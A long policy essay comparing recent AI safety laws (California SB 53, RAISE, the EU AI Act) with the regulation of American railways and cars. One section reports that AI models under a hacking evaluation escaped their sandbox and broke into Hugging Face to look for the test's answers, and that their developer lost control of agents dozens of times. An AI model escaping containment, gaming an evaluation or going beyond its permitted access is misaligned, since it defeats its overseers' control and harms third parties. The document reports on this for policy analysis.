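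In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' victory but thinks a federal standard has become more likely. Trump could veto a federal standard, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

In July 2025 the industry's allies asked for ten years without state laws and offered no federal rules in exchange. By the following summer they would have had to accept regular audits to get three years of much narrower preemption. Preemption required larger concessions as models became more capable and the public more worried.

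### Have the state laws changed what companies do?

There is little evidence so far that they have. RAISE is not yet in force, and the two best-known tests of SB 53 showed its limits.

The first came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model that OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the company's framework required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by such a model, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

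Under SB 53, the company faced a possible fine for what would previously have been only a broken promise. That risk gives developers a reason to write their frameworks more carefully, but it may also give them a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law requires a company to adopt any plan it likes, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

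The second, far more serious test came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack, and had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models escaped from their closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, apparently to look for the answers to the hacking evaluation. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions.

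SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, but the company disclosed it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the reporting duty covers incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Wiener told KQED at the time that he still considered the law strong. By September, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), he thought Newsom should have signed the original bill.

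The attack bears on the claim that a technology's harms become clear only after people have adopted it, because researchers had warned for years that a model might escape from a test. Legislators had also written loss of control into SB 53, but they defined a reportable incident so narrowly that the first major case fell outside it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 under older state laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. He had opened an investigation in August and subpoenaed the company in September. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

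Bonta is asking for fines of only $2,500 per violation, but also for a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer had found. By then, the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. These are real changes, but the attack and the investigation explain them better than SB 53 does. If Bonta wins, a general law against deceptive business practices may change how OpenAI tests its models more than SB 53, which was written for that purpose.

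### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers more models than any American state law. Developers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10²³ operations must keep technical documentation and have a policy on copyright. If training used at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attack. European officials can impose these further duties on a smaller model they consider dangerous.

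In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above California's threshold and about fifteen more that were above only the EU's, according to CSIS. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers often keep the figures needed to check this secret. The EU's AI Act also has much larger fines than California's law. A model developer can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is more.

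The duties are vague, so the EU asked independent experts to write a Code of Practice with more detailed measures. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. The hardest argument was over outside evaluation. Companies said the code's demands went beyond the Act, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who led part of the drafting, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final code requires outside evaluation but lets a developer skip it if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

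The code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. The attack on Hugging Face looks like the kind of breach the deadline was meant to cover, but it is less clear how European rules apply to an unreleased model that an American company was testing.

Governments as well as companies resisted the Act. Member states' representatives were reluctant from the beginning to impose duties on developers of frontier models. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause and warned that the rules endangered Europe's competitiveness. The European Commission, the EU's executive, refused, but in November it proposed a delay as part of a plan to reduce the regulatory burden on European business. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on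 new dates.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date in the May 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine model developers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models already on sale by August 2025 | August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
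| Rules for high-risk AI built into products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The delay applies to high-risk uses of AI and does not change the timetable for the duties on developers of general-purpose models. It therefore helped banks, manufacturers and other businesses that build or use high-risk systems more than it helped frontier developers. The Commission has been able to fine model developers only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly it will enforce their duties.

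### What lobbying achieved

Companies were most successful when they fought over particular provisions. No later bill in California, New York or Illinois revived SB 1047's shutdown requirement. SB 53 and RAISE lost their requirements for outside audits. The highest fine for a repeat violation in New York fell from $30 million to $3 million. European businesses won an extra year or more before the rules on high-risk uses apply.

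AI companies did much worse when they asked for a general exemption, as Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict. Few voters know whether a company has three days or fifteen to report an incident, but a ten-year halt to every state's AI laws is easy to understand and oppose. The moratorium also threatened the power of state officials, who had their own influence in Congress, so its defeat can't be credited to public opinion alone.

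As with the veto of SB 1047, fear of economic harm may have mattered as much as lobbying. In both places, the officials whom companies lobbied were already inclined to agree. Newsom governs a state whose budget depends heavily on the technology industry, and European governments were worried about falling behind the United States and China before any company wrote to them.

AI companies also did not always want the same thing. OpenAI called for government licensing of powerful models in 2023. While the state bills were under discussion, Anthropic published a proposed transparency law that in many respects resembles the laws that passed. A large company may prefer a modest rule it can easily meet to the risk of a stricter one, or to a different rule in each state.

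### Did the laws only write down what companies already did?

Many observers think these laws changed little. CSIS found that the strictest state bills had failed, while those that matched industry practice had become law. Twenty AI companies had already promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom himself as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". ARI adds that the law gives the state no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so it has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions.

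One reply is that AI companies' practices varied more than their promises. In a 2025 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangers such as models helping people make biological weapons. A law can change this by requiring every large developer to do what the most careful ones do.

Companies can also withdraw their promises. The same institute reported in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers. SB 53 did not prevent this, because it lets companies rewrite their frameworks as long as they publish the new versions.

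The companies' practices were also only partly their own idea. Governments negotiated the Seoul promises with them, and many of the same researchers, companies and campaigners helped write the European code and the American state laws. Companies may have adopted safety frameworks partly because they expected regulation. If so, comparing each law with what companies were doing just before it passed will understate what governments achieved.

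Supporters of SB 53 argue instead that the law was meant to produce information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a problem much like Collingridge's, in which legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. Reports from companies would help legislators write better rules later. The argument is sensible, but it depends on the state receiving reports of the most important incidents, and California received no report under SB 53 about the attack on Hugging Face.

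The supporters' better evidence is that other legislators then went further. Illinois adopted the same basic framework and added the audits that California had dropped, and the FRONTIER Act would require them nationwide. Audits go well beyond what most companies were doing voluntarily, and they address ARI's complaint that nobody checks. But only the Illinois requirement is law, and the June draft in Congress would have overridden it.

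## American railways, 1870 to 1910

In the early 1870s, farmers and merchants in the American Midwest demanded control over the prices charged by railways, which they could not do without. Between 1871 and 1874, four states passed laws to limit those charges. A federal agency did not get clear power to set maximum charges until 1906.

### One line to market

The American railway network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, according to *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (Ahamed, 2026). Justin Fox calculated in Advisor Perspectives (2025) that railway investment averaged 2.4% of GDP in the 1870s and 1880s and approached 6% at its height. The average is close to Furman's estimate of what American companies now spend on data centers, computers and communications equipment. Railways made up 63% of the stock market's value in 1900, according to *Global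 Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026).

Economists disagree about how much poorer the country would have been without railways. Robert Fogel calculated in 1964 that canals and wagons could have done most of the railways' work at an extra cost of less than 5% of national output. A later study, summarized by the technology policy institute ITIF (2020), found that GDP in 1890 would have been 24.8% lower without railways, partly because fewer businesses could have reached distant markets. Both estimates are for a country that never had railways. Losing them suddenly would have done more harm, because people had by then built farms and towns far from any canal.

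Many of these places had paid to get a railway. The legal historian Atkinson recounts that the Wisconsin towns of Berlin, Waupun and Ripon together offered about $390,000 to a company that would build a line to them. Ripon took 25 years to pay off its $130,000 share. In the 1850s about 6,000 Wisconsin farmers had mortgaged their land to buy railway shares. The shares became worthless in the financial panic of 1857, but the farmers still owed the mortgages.

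Once the line was open, a town with only one railway had little bargaining power. Companies charged more per mile for short journeys than for long ones, on which they often had competitors, and gave large shippers special rates. This fits the Collingridge dilemma well, since many towns learned how the companies would treat them only after they had borrowed the money and come to rely on the trains.

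### What the Potter Law fixed

The state rate laws are known as the Granger laws, after the Grange, a national farmers' association. For more than 75 years the Grange got most of the credit for them, according to *The Passage and Repeal of Iowa's Granger Law, 1868-1878* (Bailey, 1974). But merchants also had grievances. *C. B. & Q. v. Iowa*, a history of one of the court cases, describes how railway practices made it harder for merchants in Iowa's Mississippi River towns to get their own state's grain and lumber trade.

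Illinois passed the first of these laws in 1871, and Iowa and Minnesota followed. In Wisconsin, a coalition of Grangers, Democrats and dissatisfied Republicans elected a farmer, William Taylor, as governor in 1873. In March 1874 the legislature passed the Potter Law, which Marquette Law School's *A Rebellion of Giants* (2015) describes as the strongest of the four.

The law, formally the Wisconsin Legislature's *An Act relating to railroads, express and telegraph companies*, limited the three largest companies to three cents a mile for passengers. For grain, larger companies could charge six cents per hundred pounds for the first 25 miles, four cents for the next 25 and two cents for each further 25 miles up to 200. A ten-ton carload going 100 miles could cost at most $28. If the company charged $38, the farmer could sue for $30, three times the excess. Three commissioners, who were barred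 from owning railway shares or bonds, could lower charges further if they judged that this would not injure the company. The law exempted freight that was only passing through Wisconsin.

Within two months the presidents of the two largest companies told Governor Taylor that they would disregard the law. One of them, Alexander Mitchell of the Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul, called it "confiscation" and wrote that it had destroyed all future railway building in the state. He expected a 25% cut in freight rates to take more than three-quarters of his company's net income. This is possible if running costs are high. A company that takes in $100 and spends $67 keeps $33, and losing $25 of revenue would leave it with $8. The calculation assumes that lower rates would attract no extra traffic.

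Bondholders from outside Wisconsin also sued, asking a federal court to stop the Chicago & Northwestern from obeying the law, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. The Wisconsin Historical Society's *Potter Law (1874)* reports that the federal court upheld the law in July 1874, and that in September the state's supreme court gave the two companies until October 1 to comply. Chief Justice Edward Ryan wrote that the companies would otherwise become "a sort of *imperia in imperiis*", or independent powers within the state. Ranney, in *Chief Justice Ryan Tames*, thinks this may be the state court's most important decision ever.

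The railways thus had to accept public control less than seven months after the law passed, and they kept running trains. Their owners could not move track to another state, which is the weakness of fixed assets described earlier. But officials and towns were often reluctant to enforce the law, even against a railway they believed had broken it, because they feared losing their only line. Atkinson's *Popular Sovereignty and Railroad Regulation* found this in the history of one company, the West Wisconsin. A large company could not easily abandon a whole state, but a weak one might close a branch line, so dependence on the railways constrained small towns more than it constrained the legislature.

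### Why Wisconsin retreated

The Wisconsin Legislature began to make concessions after a year. Its 1875 amendment, *An Act to amend chapter two hundred and seventy-three*, moved mid-sized companies into the class with the loosest limits. It also excused some unfinished lines from license fees for five years, presumably to encourage their owners to finish them.

In February 1876, after Taylor had narrowly lost re-election, the Wisconsin Legislature repealed most of the Potter Law. The new act kept some controls, although historians usually describe the repeal as the end of the experiment. The three largest companies could not charge more than one of them had charged in June 1872, and all companies still faced triple damages for unreasonable or discriminatory prices. A single commissioner replaced the previous three commissioners but did not have their power to lower rates.

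In 1885, the economist Arthur Hadley gave the most influential explanation for the repeal. He wrote that the law had left the railways unable to pay dividends, that foreign investors had refused to put money into Wisconsin, that railway building had stopped, and that the men who had passed the law then hurried to repeal it. William Larrabee, a former governor of Iowa, replied that Hadley had repeated false claims by railway managers. He wrote that the states repealed their laws because they hoped commissions would work better, and that the managers accepted this as a compromise. Ranney's explanation is that the railways got a more sympathetic legislature elected.

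Detrick (1903), in *The Effects of the Granger Acts*, tested Hadley's account by comparing Wisconsin with other states, including four neighboring states that had no Granger laws (Indiana, Michigan, Nebraska and Missouri).

| | Growth of track, 1874–75 | Growth of track, 1876–77 | Average net earnings in 1874–75, compared with 1871–72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 8.7% | 5.3% | 30% higher |
| All four states with Granger laws | 6.0% | 5.5% | 29% higher |
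| Four neighboring states | 4.1% | 5.6% | 15% higher |
| United States | 5.5% | 6.7% | not given |

Wisconsin's network grew about twice as fast as its neighbors' while the law was in force. Companies may have been finishing lines they had paid for before it passed, but then Wisconsin should have fallen well behind in 1876 and 1877, and it did not. The earnings figures are weaker evidence, as Detrick admitted, because he had only two earlier years for comparison. He also found that railways paid no dividends in 18 states in 1874 and 1875, so the lack of dividends in Wisconsin proves little.

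The panic of 1873 explains the slump better. It began when the railway financier Jay Cooke's bank failed, and within two years a third of American railway bonds had stopped paying interest. FRED's *Increases in Railroad Mileage for United States* shows that new construction fell from 7,379 miles in 1871 to 4,097 in 1873, before the Potter Law existed, and to 1,711 in 1875.

The law may also have cut prices by less than the 25% and 30% that the two companies' presidents had forecast. Based on Detrick's figures, the companies' average freight charges per ton-mile fell by about 16% and 11% between 1873 and 1875, and they had already been falling for years. But these averages include freight in other states, so the reductions inside Wisconsin may have been larger.

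The repeal is still good evidence that officials fear economic harm. In January 1876 the two companies published a pamphlet saying that "a mighty industry", the railways, "lies prostrate", and the new governor took up the same theme. The legislature repealed the law the next month. As with the market fall after the 2026 elections, the slump had several causes, but the industry's defenders could blame it on a single law or vote. Structural power worked here even though the figures do not show the investment strike that officials feared. The case is poor evidence that rivals gain when one place regulates, because little construction seems to have moved to the neighboring states.

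### From the states to Congress

The Supreme Court decided the Granger cases in March 1877, a year after Wisconsin repealed most of the Potter Law. The main case, *Munn v. Illinois*, was about grain warehouses in Chicago. Chief Justice Morrison Waite held that a state could regulate the prices of a business "affected with a public interest". If legislators abused this power, he wrote, people "must resort to the polls, not to the courts". In one of the railway cases, Waite rejected the argument that a company could charge more than the Potter Law allowed if it proved the price was reasonable.

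Atkinson thinks these rulings also helped the companies. The Court decided the railways' cases on the same grounds as a case about a partnership, and so seemed to assume that the Constitution protected corporations' property as it did individuals'. Railway lawyers used this assumption in their arguments, and in 1898 the Court ruled that state limits on charges had to leave a railway a fair return on the value of its property. Judges could then strike down charges that legislators had set.

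By 1876 most states had passed laws on railway rates within their borders, according to Voteview's *American Economic History*. But much freight crossed those borders. The Wabash railway charged 15 cents per hundred pounds from Peoria, Illinois, to New York, and 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer. Illinois tried to punish this as discrimination, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that only Congress could regulate journeys between states, even for the part of the trip inside Illinois.

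Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act the following February. The act required "reasonable and just" charges, made companies publish them, and restricted charging more for a short trip than for a longer one on the same line. It also created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the first federal agency set up to regulate an industry. The commission could investigate complaints and order a company to stop overcharging, but it had to go to court if the company refused.

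For ten years the commission assumed that when it found a charge too high, it could also set the new one. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given it that power. If the commission found that 25 cents was too high and 15 cents would be fair, it could order the railway to stop charging 25 cents, but the railway could then charge 24 and wait for another complaint. A second ruling that year made the limits on short-trip prices almost useless.

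The protests continued. In Wisconsin, railways became an issue in the 1904 election for governor, and the next year Robert La Follette signed a law creating a commission that could review their charges and enforce its rulings, according to the Wisconsin Labor History Society. President Theodore Roosevelt made federal rate control a priority, and the House of Representatives passed its version of the Hepburn Act by 346 votes to 7. The Act, which became law in June 1906, let the ICC set a maximum charge after a shipper complained. A railway that objected had to obey unless it persuaded a court to intervene.

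Congress did not give a federal regulator the power to set maximum railway rates until 1906, 35 years after the first Granger law and 19 years after its own first railway act. Dependence on the railways explains only part of the delay, because Wisconsin had brought its largest railway companies under control within months in 1874. Judges caused much of the rest, first by barring states from regulating interstate trade and then by reading the federal law narrowly. Frontier AI companies also sell across state lines, so a long dispute over which government may regulate them could help them as much as winning a vote in Congress.

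The Hepburn Act is nevertheless strong evidence against the claim that a backlash can't change an industry once the economy depends on it. Six years before Congress passed the act, railways made up nearly two-thirds of the stock market. Congress acted during a boom, when investors had plenty of money to withhold, whereas Block's theory would predict such a step in a war or depression. Culpepper's theory fits better, because the president and newspapers had made railway charges an issue voters followed.

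### Did the railways want to be regulated?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it was set up to regulate. If that happened to the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the law that the railways' critics won ended up benefiting the railway companies.

Railways had high fixed costs, so in a price war a company would carry freight for almost any price above the cost of running the train. Companies tried to prevent price wars by forming pools, agreements to share traffic or revenue, but members kept cheating. In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that many executives therefore wanted the federal government to keep prices stable, and also to protect them from stricter state laws. AI companies have asked Congress to override state laws for a similar reason.

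Kolko had good evidence for some of this. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the ICC. He thought the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while doing very little, and he expected such commissions to adopt the industry's views as they aged. Railways also supported the Elkins Act of 1903, which banned the secret discounts that large shippers had been forcing them to give.

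In 1971 the economist George Stigler turned the idea into a general theory. He argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry". A company that could gain millions from a rule will spend heavily to get it, while each customer loses too little to fight it. The theory is less convincing for the early ICC, because large shippers also had millions at stake and organized to protect their interests.

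The main objection to Kolko is that the railways did not get what he says they wanted. The 1887 act banned pools, which executives had hoped to make legally enforceable. Railways then spent a decade challenging the commission in court, which suggests they did not think it served them. In 1905 they paid for a national publicity campaign against the bills that led to the Hepburn Act. Executives did not all agree, and those who preferred a weak federal commission to the Potter Law could still oppose a strong one.

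The idea of capture fits the ICC's later years better than its early ones. A 1920 law allowed pools with the commission's approval and let the commission set minimum as well as maximum charges. In 1935 Congress put trucking under the commission's control too, which helped shield railways from cheaper competitors. If the commission served the industry by then, it had taken several decades to reach that point.

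### Did rate control starve the railways?

Albro Martin's *Enterprise Denied* (1971) makes almost the opposite charge, that the ICC was too hostile to the railways. In 1910 Congress strengthened the commission's powers again by letting it suspend price increases before they took effect. Wages and other costs were rising, but the commission refused the large price increases that railways requested over the next few years. Martin argues that investors then stopped supplying the money for new track and equipment. When the First World War brought a surge of freight, the system became so congested that the government took it over in December 1917.

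The refusals are hard to reconcile with early capture, and they probably discouraged investment. Martin's critics think he gave them too much weight. The country already had most of the lines it needed, and some companies had borrowed too heavily to attract more money. New construction fell from 5,425 miles in 1906 to 3,387 in 1909, but there was another financial panic in 1907. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Rail Track Mileage and Number of Class I Rail Carriers* puts the network's peak at 254,000 miles in 1916, ten years after the Hepburn Act.

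The drawbacks of regulation became clearer as trucks took away the railways' monopoly. By the 1970s several large railway companies were bankrupt, which the same source attributes to decades of heavy regulation as well as competition from roads and airlines. In 1980 Congress let railways set most of their own prices, 74 years after giving the ICC control over those prices. Farmers had needed half as long to get that control introduced, so a rule can become entrenched just as a technology can.

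## Cars: safety, exhaust and lead

Cars and trucks took much of the railways' business, and by the 1960s Americans had arranged their lives around them. The federal government still forced carmakers to build safer and cleaner vehicles between 1966 and 1975. The companies won years of delay by warning about the cost, and in 1974 drivers themselves turned against one of the rules.

### An essential industry

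In 1966 the United States had 94 million registered vehicles and 101 million licensed drivers, about half the population, according to the Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026). ITIF's *Explaining the Relative Competitive Decline of America’s Automotive Industry* (2026) reports that American factories made 46% of the world's vehicles in 1965. From 2010 to 2019, the industry's share of GDP was about 60% of its late-1960s level, according to Deloitte (2022).

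In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit called the car "an essential pillar of the American economy" and estimated that 28% of workers outside farming made their living from the car industry and its products. That figure presumably includes truck drivers and gas station staff, since the factories employed far fewer people. Even so, no comparable share of American workers yet depends on AI.

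### General Motors and the 1966 safety law

Deaths on American roads rose by 40% between 1960 and 1966, to almost 51,000 a year. Carmakers tended to blame drivers, but in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader blamed the way companies designed their cars. His best-known target was the Corvair, made by General Motors (GM).

GM hired private detectives to follow Nader and look for ways to discredit him. In March 1966 the company's president, James Roche, apologized to him at a Senate hearing. The publicity helped make the book a bestseller, and Time later described the affair as a serious blow to GM's prestige.

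That September, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set safety standards for every new car. Nobody in either chamber voted against it. The first standards took effect in January 1968. EBSCO's *Nader Launches the Consumer Rights Movement* describes the law as a departure from the government's hands-off policy.

This fits Culpepper's theory that business loses power when voters pay attention. But senators had begun investigating car safety before the detectives made the news, and the rising number of deaths would have kept attention on the subject. GM's blunder probably made the law stronger and quicker to pass, though Congress might well have acted without it.

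### Did the law save lives?

For every 100 million miles Americans drove in 1966, 5.50 people died. By 2024 the rate was 1.19, and *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, puts it at 1.10 for 2025. What happened before 1966 makes it harder to credit the law for this fall.

| Period | Deaths per 100 million miles, first year | Deaths per 100 million miles, last year | Average fall per year |
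|---|---|---|---|
| 1926–1946 | 15.77 | 9.35 | 2.6% |
| 1946–1966 | 9.35 | 5.50 | 2.6% |
| 1966–1986 | 5.50 | 2.51 | 3.8% |
| 1986–2006 | 2.51 | 1.42 | 2.8% |
| 2006–2024 | 1.42 | 1.19 | 1.0% |

The death rate had been falling for forty years without federal safety standards. It fell faster in the twenty years after the law, but better roads, better emergency care and the lower speed limit that Congress imposed during the 1974 fuel shortage also helped.

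In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, Charles Kahane, a retired NHTSA researcher, tried to separate the effect of the cars from everything else, using estimates of how much each safety feature reduces deaths. He estimates that if 1,000 drivers died in head-on crashes in cars built to 1960 designs, energy-absorbing steering columns would have reduced the deaths to 879. If the drivers had also worn modern seat belts, 510 would have died, and with air bags as well, 381.

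Kahane applied this method to all crashes and estimated that safety features saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. For the same driver on the same roads, the risk of death in the average vehicle was 56% lower in 2012 than in 1955. The total includes lives saved by features that carmakers added voluntarily, so federal standards don't account for all of it. But he found little effect before the standards began.

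The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known objection in 1975, arguing that people drive less carefully when they feel safer. His research assistant estimated what the death rate would have been without the 1966 rules, compared it with the actual rate, and found no benefit. Accidents had become less harmful but more frequent, so about as many drivers were killed as before. If Peltzman was right, Kahane's estimate is too high, because a method based on how people fare in crashes may miss an increase in crashes.

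Later researchers found a smaller effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the safety devices' protection appeared to "swamp" it. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most earlier studies had found some offsetting behavior, although they relied on national or state totals.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) tests more directly whether belts make drivers careless. If they do, laws that require belts should lead to more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. A comparison of states between 1983 and 2019 found little sign of this, though a few versions of the analysis did show an increase. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5% to 9%.

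Peltzman still thinks regulation changes how people behave, but he no longer defends his estimate. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask a student who submitted it today to redo it.

### The car that would not start

In the early 1970s, most Americans didn't wear their seat belts. For 1974 models, regulators let carmakers choose between protection that worked automatically, such as air bags, and an interlock, which prevented the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled up. Ford had promoted the interlock as a cheaper alternative to air bags, and nearly all 1974 cars had one.

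Drivers hated the seat-belt interlock. A dog or a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. In October 1974, little more than a year after cars with interlocks went on sale, Congress barred regulators from requiring them, or from requiring warning buzzers that lasted more than eight seconds.

The seat belts stayed in the cars. In 1984, states began to fine people who did not wear them. Kahane estimates that all safety features together saved about 4,800 lives in 1984 and 11,300 in 1988. Many drivers who would not tolerate a device that enforced belt use every time they drove came to accept the small risk of a fine.

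Voters defeated the interlock rule, so carmakers did not have to. Public attention strengthens whatever voters want, and sometimes they want less regulation. They might also reject a legally required safety check that interrupted every conversation with a chatbot.

### A target nobody could yet meet

A technology-forcing standard is a legal requirement that existing products cannot meet, meant to make an industry develop products that can. Early federal limits on car exhaust required only what was already feasible, and progress was slow. The health secretary complained in 1967 that the technology "tended to meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls.

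Congress changed the approach at the end of 1970 in amendments usually called the Clean Air Act of 1970. By the 1975 model year, new cars had to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than the 1970 rules allowed. Carbon monoxide is a poisonous gas, and hydrocarbons, mostly unburned fuel, help form smog. Companies could ask the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for one year's delay if they had tried in good faith to comply and the technology was still unavailable.

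General Motors complained in 1972 that the law had moved the government's 1980 goals up to 1975. The most promising device for meeting them was the catalytic converter, which passes exhaust over a coating of metals such as platinum. On the coating, carbon monoxide and unburned fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. GM vice president Earnest Starkman warned that putting converters on every 1975 model could cause "complete stoppage of the entire production". The Cry Wolf Project, which collects such industry predictions, quotes him as adding that suppliers and whole communities would suffer.

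In May 1972 the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused the delay. He had test results from about 500 vehicles, but only one had met the standards and none had been driven the required 50,000 miles with a complete system. His staff adjusted the companies' data to predict how their cars would perform by 1975. Carmakers sued over the refusal.

The D.C. Circuit agreed that the EPA could rely on predictions, but wanted better reasons for them. The judges also thought that wrongly refusing a delay would be worse than wrongly granting one. A wrongly granted delay would mean another year of dirtier air, while a wrong refusal might close factories in an industry that supported more than a quarter of the workforce. In February 1973 they told Ruckelshaus to reconsider. Block and Lindblom thought fear of economic harm restrained elected officials, and in this case it also influenced judges.

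Ruckelshaus granted the delay that April but set strict temporary limits. According to the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), he worried most that companies would run short of parts or make assembly mistakes if they put converters on every car at once. He therefore set limits that would require converters in California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so that each company could practice on a smaller number.

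| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Temporary limit for 1975, most states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Temporary limit for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original target for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Federal limit, 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

GM's chairman said he was "dismayed" even by the temporary limits, Time reported. But production did not stop. A later study for the California Air Resources Board found that almost all carmakers installed converters in 1975, including on many cars that Ruckelshaus had expected not to need them. The temporary limits outside California were 83% below the emissions of a car without emission controls.

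The companies were right that the controls would be expensive. The National Academy of Sciences had estimated that they would add about $138 to the price of a 1975 car, and the California study called the actual costs significant. The converter saved some money, because engineers could retune engines that earlier pollution controls had made less efficient. These savings make the net cost hard to compare with the forecasts, but the controls did not cause anything like the shutdown that Starkman had described.

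Carmakers kept asking for more time, with some success. In 1975 they told the EPA that stricter controls would force them to stop making some models and add to unemployment, according to the Congressional Record. That June, President Gerald Ford asked Congress to keep the existing limits until 1981 (White House, *Press Conference of Frank Zarb*, 1975). After several postponements, the original hydrocarbon limit took effect for 1980 models and the carbon monoxide limit for 1981 models. The original target for nitrogen oxides, 0.4 grams per mile by 1976, did not become the federal limit until the 1990s.

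### How the converter helped to remove lead

Oil companies began adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. Public health experts warned almost immediately that the exhaust could poison people. The government heard the warning but still let the industry grow.

Lead also ruins catalytic converters by coating the metal surface so that exhaust gases can't reach it. The EPA therefore required large gas stations to sell unleaded gasoline from 1974, in time for the first cars with converters. As drivers replaced their old cars, sales of leaded gasoline shrank.

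In 1973 the EPA also regulated lead directly, ordering refiners to reduce the amount in gasoline step by step to protect public health. Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, sued and won at first, but the full D.C. Circuit upheld the rules in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The agency cut the limit sharply in the mid-1980s, and selling leaded gasoline for ordinary road vehicles has been illegal since 1996.

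In national health surveys, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell from 14.6 micrograms per deciliter in early 1976 to 9.2 in early 1980. Averaged over longer survey periods, it fell 78%, from 12.8 in 1976–1980 to 2.8 in 1988–1991. Manufacturers were also removing lead from food cans and paint, so gasoline does not account for all of the improvement. But the decline closely tracked the fall in the amount of lead refiners used.

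Congress had wanted cleaner exhaust, and the catalytic converters that achieved it gave refiners a reason to produce a second, unleaded fuel. By the time the EPA banned leaded gasoline altogether, few drivers needed it. A ban in 1970 would have been much harder on the owners of older cars.

### What survives in 2026

The limits on the original pollutants are still in force more than fifty years later, but in February 2026 the EPA repealed the federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles when it withdrew their legal basis, a 2009 finding that these gases endanger the public. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls this the largest deregulatory action in American history.

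The repeal did not change the standards for older pollutants and toxic substances, or the requirements for testing and labeling fuel economy, according to J. J. Keller's *EPA reverses Endangerment Finding, scraps GHG emission standards for vehicles*. But Congress had already weakened the fuel economy standards in 2025 by cutting the penalty for missing them to zero.

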